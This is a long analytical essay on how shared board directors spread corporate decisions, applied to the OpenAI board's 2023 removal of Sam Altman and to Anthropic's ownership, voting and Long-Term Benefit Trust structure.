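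Shi checked for such effects using pairs of companies whose shared director had already left, where the director's 72nd birthday should make no difference. None of the eight coefficients was significant at the 5% level. But the coefficient for large dividend increases was about 0.11 points, slightly larger than the 0.10-point change behind the main estimate. The main dividend estimate also lost its significance when Shi added other retirement ages, and interlocked companies made more large dividend increases in general, whether or not their partner had done so first. This dividend estimate probably should not count for much.

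The estimate for new share issues also lost significance when Shi used other retirement ages. The estimate for forward splits remained significant, but the different ages implied conflicting effects once Shi included 75. The most robust finding is that shared directors spread the decision to start paying dividends.

Shi also tested whether other ties could explain the results. The estimates barely changed after controlling for whether one company was a major customer of the other, whether the same activist hedge fund had targeted both, or whether one institution owned at least 5% of both. Companies targeted by the same activist hedge fund were less likely to copy each other on several actions, perhaps because such funds press for changes specific to each company.

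Some directors seem to spread decisions more than others. For dividend initiations, large dividend increases and forward splits, the effect was about a third weaker when the shared director sat on more than three boards. For several actions, it was stronger when the director had served for four years or more, and when outsiders dominated the board. Shi's explanation for the outsider result is that outside directors know less about the company and so rely more on what they learn elsewhere. These comparisons are less reliable than the main estimates, because retirement ages don't randomise which directors are busy or which boards outsiders dominate.

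### When the inner circle disappeared

The classic studies described a network that has since changed. Chu and Davis followed the boards of about 1,500 large American companies each year from 1997 to 2010. Seventeen people sat on six or more of these boards in 2000, and nobody did in 2010. The average number of interlocks per company fell from 7.14 to 4.98.

They trace this to a change in whom boards wanted. In 1997, a director with three or more seats was 2.2 times as likely to gain another as a director with one seat. By 2009, the ratio had fallen to 0.66. After the scandals at Enron and WorldCom in the early 2000s, investors began to see directors with many seats as overstretched. In 2004 Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote, started recommending votes against anyone with more than six. Fewer than ten people were over that limit, but the policy reflected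 a wider change in attitude.

Chu and Davis then asked whether three classic findings still held. One was Useem's inner circle of directors who sit on several boards. In 1997, directors with at least four seats linked 258 of the largest companies into a single group. By 2010 little of this network was left, and the largest such group had 17 companies.

The other two findings come from simulations. One applied Davis's estimates for poison pills to the 1982 and 2010 networks. After five simulated years, 62% of companies had adopted a pill in the 1982 network and 50% in the 2010 network. In the other, which simulated political donations, two executives on the same board differed by 24 points on average in the 1997 network and by 30 points in the 2010 network, compared with 37 points for two executives picked at random in 1997.

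Chu and Davis conclude that the classic findings "no longer hold", but this is an overstatement for poison pills, since half of the simulated companies still adopted one. The simulations also change only the number and arrangement of ties and assume that each tie works as it did before, so they cannot show whether a single shared director still spreads a practice. Shi suggests that one does, using data up to 2023. The two papers are compatible, because companies can still copy those they share a director with, even if a network with fewer ties makes it harder for a practice to reach every company.

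Barzuza and Curtis (2015), in *Board Interlocks and Corporate Governance*, conclude from the legal and financial literature that both good and bad governance practices spread through interlocks. Interlocks matter even for practices that professionals watch closely, so they probably do more than carry information. Barzuza and Curtis also report that companies with better-connected boards tend to have higher returns, but think it too early to draw strong conclusions about whether interlocks are desirable. A practice that spreads between boards can be bad even for the directors who vote for it. Johnson, Karpoff and Wittry found that directors who adopted poison pills later suffered in their careers, and that poor company performance did not explain this.

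### Shared directors between competitors

The law is strictest when the two companies compete. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a 1914 US law, bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations if both exceed a size threshold that rises each year. The companies count as competitors if an agreement between them to limit competition would break antitrust law. Companies whose competing business is very small are exempt.

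The US Department of Justice calls such an interlock a "per se" violation, meaning that it is illegal in itself. The government does not have to prove that the shared director passed on secrets, raised prices or did anything else wrong. This avoids the problem that Manski described, since nobody has to show that the director changed a company's behaviour. Congress considered the opportunity to coordinate reason enough for the ban.

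Enforcement of the law on interlocks has been light. *Interlocking Directorates, Competition, and Innovation*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the economist Roma Poberejsky about his own research, counts 11 Justice Department cases about interlocks out of 2,368 antitrust cases between 1899 and 2022. The usual remedy is for the director to resign, and the law allows a year to do so. Eric Schmidt and Arthur Levinson each sat on the boards of both Apple and Google while the two companies were developing rival mobile operating systems. The Justice Department has taken more interest in interlocks since 2022.

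Poberejsky studied competitors that lost a shared director for outside reasons, such as a death or a merger that dismissed a whole board. Their return on assets, a measure of profitability, fell by about 3 percentage points, or roughly a quarter of earnings, in the following year and did not recover. He attributes the fall to the loss of the interlock rather than the loss of the individual director. These companies also tended to appoint new directors who already sat on other boards, including rivals' boards.

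If the profits came from weaker competition, this is the kind of harm Section 8 was meant to prevent. Poberejsky thinks a shared director reduces each company's uncertainty about its rival's plans. But he also found a possible benefit. After losing a shared director, rivals that worked on similar technology moved closer together in their research and produced fewer patents, probably because the director had been steering them away from duplicating each other's projects. He warns that this may not apply in other industries, such as grocery retail.

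Section 8 would be relevant to a director who sat on the boards of both OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell competing products, but not to one shared by Anthropic and METR, because an evaluator does not compete with the company it evaluates. Some OpenAI directors gave up their seats when their other interests began to conflict with the company's. Section 8 cases usually end in the same remedy, but a conflict of interest does not have to involve a competitor.

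### What carries over to nonprofits and AI laboratories

The corporate research is most informative about decisions that a board makes itself and has some freedom over. At a nonprofit or an AI company, those might include conflict-of-interest rules, executive pay, disclosure policies and limits on whose money to accept. If two AI safety organisations share an active director, it is reasonable to expect some of these policies to converge. But an evaluator's staff usually produce its verdicts on models, often without the board's involvement, and none of these studies measured anything similar. Burris's data on donations come closest to measuring opinion, although his study could not separate influence from selection.

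One shared director also has a weak effect. Shi's first comparison implied about two extra dividend initiations per hundred companies over four years. Among 40 AI safety organisations, an effect of that size would mean less than one extra adopter, which no statistical test could detect. Davis's results for poison pills were much stronger, but mainly for companies with ties to several earlier adopters. Counting an organisation's ties to earlier adopters of a policy would therefore be more informative than counting all its ties.

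Nonprofit boards often consist mainly of outsiders, which made copying more likely in Shi's study. But people who sit on many boards account for a disproportionate share of the links on a network map, and they spread decisions less effectively than directors with fewer seats. The links that make a network look dense may therefore carry the least influence.

Most ties on maps of AI safety are not board seats. Chu and Davis note that directors meet regularly and face to face, so information can travel both ways, whereas universities that hire each other's graduates may have no continuing contact. Shi's estimates are for active interlocks, so they don't show that a former seat is equivalent to a current one. Claims that past employment, a completed fellowship or an old grant spreads behaviour need separate evidence.

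A common funder is perhaps most like a large shareholder with stakes in several companies. Shi found that two companies with the same 5% owner were more likely to copy each other on three of the eight actions, but only by 0.01 to 0.09 percentage points. Shi did not use an instrument for these estimates, so they could reflect selection. A large funder might also have much more power over a small nonprofit than a 5% shareholder has over a listed company, especially if the funder provides most of the nonprofit's income. The French evidence is a reason to check whether a shared director represents someone with that kind of power.

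Few AI safety organisations are likely to have directors approaching 72, but other departures could serve the same purpose, such as those caused by a fixed term limit, an illness or a new government job that requires giving up outside posts. An analyst could compare both organisations' policies before and after the departure with those of similar organisations that never shared a director. With so few cases, minutes and dated drafts that show where a policy came from would probably be more convincing than a regression.

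## The OpenAI board from 2017 to November 2023

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and under the same arrangement Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In November 2023 four of the board's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. Two of the four had ties to effective altruism, and one of those two had worked at Open Philanthropy. Critics often connect the 2017 arrangement to Altman's removal.

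### A grant that came with a seat

OpenAI was still a nonprofit research laboratory in 2017. It first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied with a larger proposal of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the grant's benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. Karnofsky would oversee OpenAI's safety and governance work with one other director, and he planned to visit about once a week and argue for more research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

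The explanation is also unusually direct evidence about the two organizations' outlooks. Open Philanthropy called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us", but it had disagreed with their early emphasis on distributing AI widely and expected further disagreements. So it chose a partner with similar views (selection) and hoped to change that partner's actions (influence).

Open Philanthropy disclosed personal relationships at the end of the page. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that its technical advisers had largely shaped its view that OpenAI was one of the two laboratories most worth working with. It did not say whether Amodei and Christiano were among those advisers.

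According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing relationship disclosures like this one in August 2017 and removed most of the old ones. An analyst who collects personal ties from grant pages will therefore find the OpenAI ones and miss most of the rest. Good Ventures also lists the same $30 million grant on its own site, so merging its list with Open Philanthropy's without checking for duplicates would count the grant twice.

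In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI did not need the money from Open Philanthropy's grant and must have wanted a safety funder's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI had other large sources of revenue, which supports his premise, but his claim about what OpenAI wanted is an inference.

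### Who held the seats

Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after the three-year grant had ended and the Amodeis had left OpenAI to found Anthropic. Helen Toner joined later that year. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and was by then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy largely funded. The published terms of the grant gave Open Philanthropy no right to name a successor to Karnofsky, though people often describe Toner as having inherited his seat.

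The other outside directors had quite different ties:

| Person or company | Position at OpenAI | Main outside ties | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Director, 2017–2021 | Open Philanthropy; later, family at Anthropic | Funder, then competitor |
| Helen Toner | Director, 2021–2023 | Former Open Philanthropy employee | Past funder |
| Tasha McCauley | Director, 2018–2023 | Board of Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism | Movement organisation |
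| Reid Hoffman | Director until March 2023 | Microsoft's board; the venture capital firm Greylock; co-founder of Inflection AI | Investor and competitor |
| Shivon Zilis | Director until March 2023 | Executive at Elon Musk's company Neuralink | Competitor, once Musk founded xAI |
| Adam D'Angelo | Director since 2018 | Chief executive of Quora, whose app Poe offers models from OpenAI and its rivals | Customer, and partly a competitor |
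| Microsoft | Non-voting observer, 2023–2024 | Its own investment | Investor |

Reid Hoffman was the clearest board interlock in the strict sense, because he sat on the boards of both OpenAI and its largest investor. He resigned in March 2023, saying that he wanted to avoid conflicts with Greylock's investments in AI start-ups. D'Angelo's row could also include his directorship of Asana, the software company that Dustin Moskovitz co-founded and ran. That would tie D'Angelo to Open Philanthropy's main donor, so whether he counts as an "untied" director depends on which organizations the analyst includes.

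Zilis and Reid Hoffman left in the same month. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left that summer to run for president. The board shrank from nine members to six: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley. Four votes were now a majority, which they would not have been on a board of nine. Sutskever said in an October 2025 deposition that he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and that a run of departures had brought this about.

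### What each reading predicts

The investor Vinod Khosla, whose firm had backed OpenAI, blamed Sam Altman's removal on the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'". His claim is about a shared outlook, but others go further and suggest that the network coordinated the removal. If it did, the directors with ties to it would probably have started the process or persuaded the others, been in touch with Open Philanthropy or Anthropic beforehand, and had a successor from the same circle in mind.

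If the directors instead removed Altman because they no longer trusted him, the complaints would come from people who had worked closely with him, whatever their ties, and would mostly concern his honesty. Support for the removal would not depend on whether someone was an effective altruist, and the directors might have had no real plan for what came next.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit by Musk, a co-founder who left OpenAI's board in 2018, accusing the company of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. The verdict did not decide why the directors had removed Altman, but several of them testified under oath in the case.

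### Who started it, and why

Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns about Altman, according to the live blog of the trial by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year. In Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, he describes compiling a 52-page document for the board that showed a "consistent pattern of lying". In his deposition he said that D'Angelo had probably asked him for it, and that most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever and D'Angelo, neither of whom has a known tie to effective altruism, were therefore involved from early on, and much of the evidence came from an executive who was not on the board.

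Sutskever also said he had not often dealt with Toner or McCauley. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, and at one point supported removing her from the board. The four seem unlikely to have been a standing alliance if one of them had supported removing another a few weeks earlier.

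The four directors coordinated with each other. Sutskever kept the document from Altman because he feared Altman would make the discussions "disappear", and he sent it by a form of disappearing email because he worried it would leak. Directors who want to remove a chief executive usually have to talk privately first, so their coordination does not show that anyone outside the board was involved.

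The directors' stated reasons have been fairly consistent. Toner told the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2023 that the issue was a lack of trust, not AI safety, as Fortune (2023) reported. At the trial she described a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour. She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter, which led her to believe that Altman did not want to help the board oversee the company. McCauley testified that Altman had misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

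Zilis is a useful comparison because she had no tie to effective altruism and had left before the vote. She testified that the "entire board" had been extremely concerned about the ChatGPT launch. However, she is close to Musk and was a witness for his side, so she had reasons to criticize Altman.

Trust and safety are hard to separate here. The same report on the lawsuit lists a deployment of GPT-4 in India among the board's red flags, and Courthouse News reported Toner's view that OpenAI's nonprofit mission was "deeply related" to safety. A director who thinks advanced AI could be catastrophic will probably be more alarmed by a chief executive who withholds information than a director who sees it as ordinary software. Murati's testimony fits this. She accused Altman of "creating chaos" and of sometimes deceiving her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief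 says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026), but she still wanted him to stay. Neither D'Angelo nor Sutskever had the effective-altruist tie, but both voted to remove him, and Sutskever also testified that Altman's conduct was bad for the goal of building safe AI, so concern about AI risk was not confined to one movement.

### The approach to Anthropic

The best evidence for a network explanation comes from Saturday 18 November, the day after the removal. Sutskever recalled that Toner told the other directors that day about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Dario and Daniela Amodei then joined a call with the board. Sutskever opposed the merger and recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

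Accounts differ on who initiated contact. Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. Stephanie Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reported in November 2023 that the board had approached Dario Amodei, and that the merger was part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Toner publicly disputed Sutskever's account after his deposition was released, according to the Marketing AI Institute. She later testified that she saw Amodei as "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", as quoted in AIChief's *OpenAI Board Eyed Anthropic Merger During "The Blip"*.

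A director with friends at Anthropic may well have found it easier to approach Amodei, but he was also an obvious candidate. He had led research at OpenAI and ran its closest rival, and few other people had that experience. The board eventually appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who had publicly favoured slowing down AI development. Shear said when he took the job that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. His appointment is some evidence that he and the board shared an outlook, but the board had first put Murati in charge, so it probably had not chosen a successor from the same circle in advance.

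OpenAI's lawyers clearly thought the network mattered. At the deposition they asked Sutskever about a chain of ties from Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky, and then to Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law at Anthropic. They also asked whether anyone from Anthropic had contacted a director in November 2023. Sutskever said he had heard speculation but nothing definite. The chain shows that a channel existed, but a message sent before 17 November would be much stronger evidence that anyone used it.

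### The outside review

The deal that restored Altman within days added former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor and economist Larry Summers to the board. They oversaw an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. According to a summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that Altman was removed because trust between him and the old board had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal.

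The summary supports the trust explanation, but OpenAI never published the underlying findings, and the company had an interest in reassuring customers that its products were safe. Zilis testified that her greatest worry about the affair was the failure to tell the public what had really happened. The review also did not set out to investigate the directors' outside ties, so the fact that it didn't mention effective altruism is only weak evidence about whether those ties played a role.

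### Why one vote cannot settle it

The votes are very weak evidence about the effect of the ties. If four votes for removal had fallen at random among six directors, both tied directors would have been among the four 40% of the time (6 of the 15 possible pairs). Excluding Altman, who was very unlikely to vote to remove himself, raises the figure to 60%. Brockman was also a target, since the board removed him as its chair. The other four directors all voted for removal, so the tied and untied directors among them did not vote differently.

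The tied directors may still have made a difference. Four is the smallest majority of six, so if Altman and Brockman had both voted against, all four other votes would have been necessary. If someone friendlier to Altman had replaced Karnofsky, the removal would probably have failed, but it would probably also have failed with such a person in D'Angelo's or Sutskever's seat. To attribute the removal to the ties, an analyst would need to know how a director without them would have voted in Toner's or McCauley's seat. Reid Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had heard some of the same complaints, but they left before the vote.

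The ties may have mattered earlier, by influencing who joined the board. Open Philanthropy paid in 2017 for a role in OpenAI's governance, and for the next six years people who worried about AI risk and took oversight seriously held seats on the board. They could have acted on those views without instructions. The evidence fits this explanation better than it fits coordination, which is a stronger claim.

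Later testimony also has limits. The former directors were defending a decision that had led to most of them losing their seats, and Sutskever still owned about $7 billion of OpenAI stock when he testified. Tech Brew reported that a *New Yorker* investigation published in April 2026 drew on his memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei. Amodei wrote the notes while he worked at OpenAI, so they show that complaints about Altman were years old by 2023, but they do not show that he shared them with the directors who voted.

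### Microsoft and the board since 2023

Microsoft had no seat on the board in November 2023, so a map of board seats would have left it out, but it probably affected the outcome more than any director's outside tie. It offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other staff into a new subsidiary, and most employees threatened to go. Zilis recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying that the company was "below them, above them, around them".

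Microsoft gained an observer seat on the board only after Altman returned. The seat let it attend meetings and read confidential papers but not vote. Microsoft gave the seat up in July 2024, while competition regulators were examining its relationship with OpenAI, and said that the new board's progress had made the role unnecessary. A dated map would show Microsoft's tie to the board appearing after the crisis, by which time Microsoft had already used its influence.

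Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board as part of the deal, but D'Angelo stayed. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business, now owns 26% of it, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved that structure in October 2025, the foundation's directors were Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo, Summers, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Nicole Seligman. Summers resigned the following month. Taylor was still chair in May 2026, when Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) listed him among the trial's witnesses.

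None of them is known for having worked at Open Philanthropy or an effective altruist charity. Their outside ties are mostly commercial. Taylor runs Sierra, which sells AI customer-service agents. Ogunlesi founded an infrastructure investor, now part of BlackRock, that has joined Microsoft in financing data centres. Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, co-founded Gray Swan, a security company whose tests Anthropic also uses. This is the closest remaining tie between the board and a competitor. OpenAI's staff have more direct ties. Its head of preparedness, Dylan Scandinaro, came from Anthropic in February 2026.

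## Who owns, votes and appoints at Anthropic

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but Microsoft and the staff had enough power of other kinds to bring him back. Anthropic also divides power, and has put most of the division in writing. Amazon and Google own the largest stakes, the co-founders control the shareholder vote, and a trust appoints most of the directors. Which party is at the centre of a map of Anthropic therefore depends on whether the lines show ownership, voting or appointments.

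The details became public because Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October and amended in November, describes five classes of share:

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
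|---|---|---|---|
| A | Founders, staff, funds and the public | One per share, 49.9% of the total between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company of the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
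| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |

A map based on a list of shareholders ranked by the value of their holdings would leave out Founder LLC and the trust, the two parties with the most formal power.

### The owners

After the listing, Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*, which took the figures from the amendment of 17 November. Amazon could own 23.8% if it converted all its notes (loans that the lender can exchange for shares), but it has chosen to stay under a contractual limit. Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026) gives the limit as 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. Amazon's 14.7% is above 12%, so its limit is presumably based on a larger share count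 that includes shares not yet issued.

These stakes are projections, and Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned. In November, it planned to sell 801.3 million new shares, with existing holders selling another 23.6 million, at $70 to $78 each (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic IPO*). The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reported a final sale of 980 million shares at $83. The extra shares would lower Amazon's stake by only about 0.2 percentage points and would not affect Class F, whose 50.1% is fixed however many shares Anthropic issues.

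The founders are the next largest group. Each held 3.6% or 3.7% of Class A before the offering and 3.2% after it, according to prospectus figures reported by Financial Express. Each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, worth $250 million at the middle of the price range. Those seven sales add up to 23.6 million shares, which is all that existing holders were offering, so under that plan no early investor was selling. Together the founders kept roughly an eighth of the shares outstanding. The Korea Times puts their stake at about 10%, probably because it includes options and unconverted notes in the total number of shares.

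Daniela Amodei's figure includes options and stock units that belong to her husband, Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy. He is therefore among the owners through his job at Anthropic, not through any grant.

### Tallinn, Moskovitz and FTX

Amazon and Google are the only outside shareholders with stakes large enough for the prospectus to name them. The funders who appear on most maps of AI safety have smaller stakes, which have to be worked out from other sources.

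Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, which raised $124 million at a valuation of $623 million, according to the Estonian newspaper Äripäev. At that price, the round's investors together bought about a fifth of the company. Tallinn's stake is not public, but he told the newspaper that several later rounds had diluted it considerably. He is also a non-voting observer on the board.

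Dustin Moskovitz invested in the same round and later moved shares to Good Ventures. Neither those shares nor the foundation's grants give him a seat on Anthropic's board.

Early investors like these had at most a small say in one board seat. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, examines the company's charter as it stood just before the listing. Holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that start-up investors usually receive, together elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital.

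FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, is the early investor that critics mention most, because its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also a leading donor to effective altruist causes. Dario Amodei has said that he gave Bankman-Fried non-voting shares and kept him off the board. The share-trading platform Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the stake at roughly 8% and says FTX's bankruptcy estate sold it to institutional investors in 2024 for a reported $884 million. That sum probably covers only part of the stake, because it would buy less than 5% of the company at the $18.1 billion valuation that Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024) gives for that spring. FTX's tie to Anthropic ended before the company listed.

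### The deciding vote

Ordinary shareholder matters need a majority, so Founder LLC, with 50.1% of the votes, can decide all of them even if every other shareholder votes against it. The 50.1% figure therefore understates its power over these matters.

Each of the seven founders in Founder LLC has one vote, so any four decide how the Class F share votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member. If the members cannot agree, the share votes in proportion to all other votes, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A tie is impossible while all seven vote, but it could happen once one has left. Each founder also has about 1.6% of the total vote through personal Class A shares, so the seven cast about 61% when they vote together.

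The founders did not always have this power. The Legal 500 compared the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found no Class F share in the first. Before the listing, common shareholders elected two directors and preferred shareholders elected one. After the listing, Class F and Class A holders elect all three together. In practice the founders choose them, and the outside investors have lost the only seat they controlled.

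Dario Amodei also votes 4,621,120 shares that belong to donor-advised funds, under agreements that the charities cannot revoke. These shares carry only about 0.03% of the total vote, but they show why an analyst should record ownership and voting power separately, since the charities will get the money from shares that Amodei votes.

### The trust and the people it appoints

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023 and named five trustees, who were to serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trust now holds the single Class T share, which lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors.

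The table lists the trustees and the directors whom Anthropic has announced or the press has named, with their main outside ties:

| Person | Role at Anthropic | Other posts | Where the tie leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah | Trustee since 2023, now chair | Clinton Health Access Initiative; formerly GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded | Health, effective altruism |
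| Kanika Bahl | Trustee from 2023 | Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has recommended | Health, effective altruism |
| Zach Robinson | Trustee from 2023 | Effective Ventures US, later the Centre for Effective Altruism | Effective altruism |
| Paul Christiano | Trustee, 2023–2024 | Alignment Research Center, where METR began; then the US AI Safety Institute | AI safety, then government |
| Jason Matheny | Trustee, 2023 | RAND; earlier Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Government, with safety funding |
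| Richard Fontaine | Trustee from 2025 | Center for a New American Security | National security |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Trustee from 2026 | Carnegie Endowment; formerly a California Supreme Court justice | Government, foreign policy |
| Ben Bernanke | Trustee in 2026 | Formerly chair of the Federal Reserve | Government |
| Dario Amodei | Director, chief executive | Signed the Giving What We Can pledge | Effective altruism, personal |
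| Daniela Amodei | Director, president and chair | Married to Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy, personal |
| Yasmin Razavi | Director | Spark Capital | Business |
| Reed Hastings | Director, trust's choice | Co-founder of Netflix | Business |
| Chris Liddell | Director, trust's choice | Formerly Microsoft, General Motors and the Trump White House | Business, government |
| Vas Narasimhan | Director, trust's choice | Chief executive of Novartis | Health, business |
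| Jay Kreps | Director, trust's choice, 2024–2026 | Software company Confluent | Business |
| Luke Muehlhauser | Director until 2024 | Open Philanthropy | Safety funder |

In 2023 most of the trustees had a clear tie to effective altruism or to organisations that its donors supported. Trustees choose their own successors, and most of those who joined later came from outside that circle, mainly from government and foreign policy. The four directors the trust chose came from business, health and government.

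The trust was entitled to choose a majority of the board, but for part of 2026 its appointees were not a majority. Kreps resigned in May, and his seat was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three elected by shareholders. According to loops, the chief executive had the casting vote if they tied. The trustees could have restored the majority at any time by filling the seat.

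The seat assignments after the listing are less clear. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on a September draft, puts the Amodeis and one director still to be named in the three shareholder seats. If that was the only vacancy, Razavi must have moved to one of the trust's four seats. The trust would then have a working majority, but one of its four directors would be a partner at an investor in the company.

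### One company, three centres

The same parties look very different in the three networks:

| Party | Owning | Voting on general matters | Appointing directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | None | None |
| Google | 13.7% | None | None |
| Seven founders | About 13% | About 61% | 3 of 7, in practice |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | None | 4 of 7 |
| Everyone else | About 59% | About 39% | None, in practice |

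Amazon is the most central owner, the founders the most central voters, and the trust the most central appointer. A chart that merged ownership, voting and appointment ties would give Amazon, Google, Tallinn and the trust one line each to Anthropic, making the trust look no more important than a shareholder with no vote.

The table leaves out commercial agreements. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s figures for what Anthropic has agreed to spend on cloud computing: $111 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $31 billion with Microsoft. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that up to $30 billion of Google's funding depends partly on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. Amazon and Google could probably put a lot of pressure on Anthropic without any votes, as Microsoft did at OpenAI.

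### Do safety funders control the company?

The formal evidence is against safety funders controlling Anthropic. None of them can elect a director, and Tallinn's observer seat carries no vote. The closest thing to control was Muehlhauser's seat on Anthropic's board while he worked at Open Philanthropy, which was a board interlock in the broad sense. The interlock ended in 2024, and one seat would not have been a majority.

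Some safety advocates also oppose Anthropic's actions. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, an open letter in the week of the listing urged people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good." Safety advocates would be less likely to protest outside Anthropic's offices if their movement controlled the company.

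Critics have a better case if they focus on the founders' outlook instead of the funders. The founders control the vote, chose the first trustees' terms of office and, in practice, will fill three board seats. Two founders have close personal ties to people and institutions in effective altruism. The founders' shared views on AI risk probably affect how they run Anthropic, but they held those views before they had any of these investors, and their power comes from the charter, not from Moskovitz's or Tallinn's money.

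### Who can overrule the trust

The opposite claim, that the trust has no real power, has some support. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can only elect and remove directors, who would have to dismiss the chief executive themselves. Anthropic also said when it announced the trust in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could amend it without the trustees' consent. Loops found no such provision in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then private. Anthropic has since published that agreement with the prospectus.

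The listing changed who matters most in an override. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as now letting the founders and employees overrule the trust together. Employees take part through Class E shares, which Anthropic allocates almost entirely in proportion to the stock each has pledged to charity. Rijo reports that employees lose these shares if they join a competitor. Staff who pledged early and heavily will therefore matter most. Some of them probably share the founders' sympathy with effective altruism, but Anthropic has not published a list of holders to confirm this.

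The trust's power therefore depends on the founders and employees. If both groups oppose the trustees, the trustees will probably lose. If the employees side with the trust, its decisions should stand even if the founders are united against it. They should also stand if the founders are divided, because Founder LLC could not then supply its part of the override. Amazon, Google and the public cannot remove the trustees in any of these cases, so the trust is a real barrier to outside investors, even if it is a weak one to the founders.

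The directors the trustees appoint could also dismiss a chief executive before anyone had organised an override. The Straits Times reports that founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they quit, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause", so a dismissed founder might also lose a vote there. Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote as well as the threat of leaving, whereas OpenAI's employees could only threaten to leave in 2023.

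Whoever wins such a dispute, Anthropic's directors must still balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, because it is a public benefit corporation. Experts interviewed for Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* thought this duty left the company wide leeway to decide whether it was benefiting society. It probably does more to protect directors who turn down profitable work than to force them to turn it down.

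Power will shift towards the trust as founders leave. Class F begins to expire once two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain, and Class E expires with it. This would remove the means Mowshowitz describes for overruling the trust. The board would then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to The Standard (2026). A new shareholder majority would need several years to replace even the directors the trust does not choose.

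## Tracing grants through public records: MATS and Epoch AI

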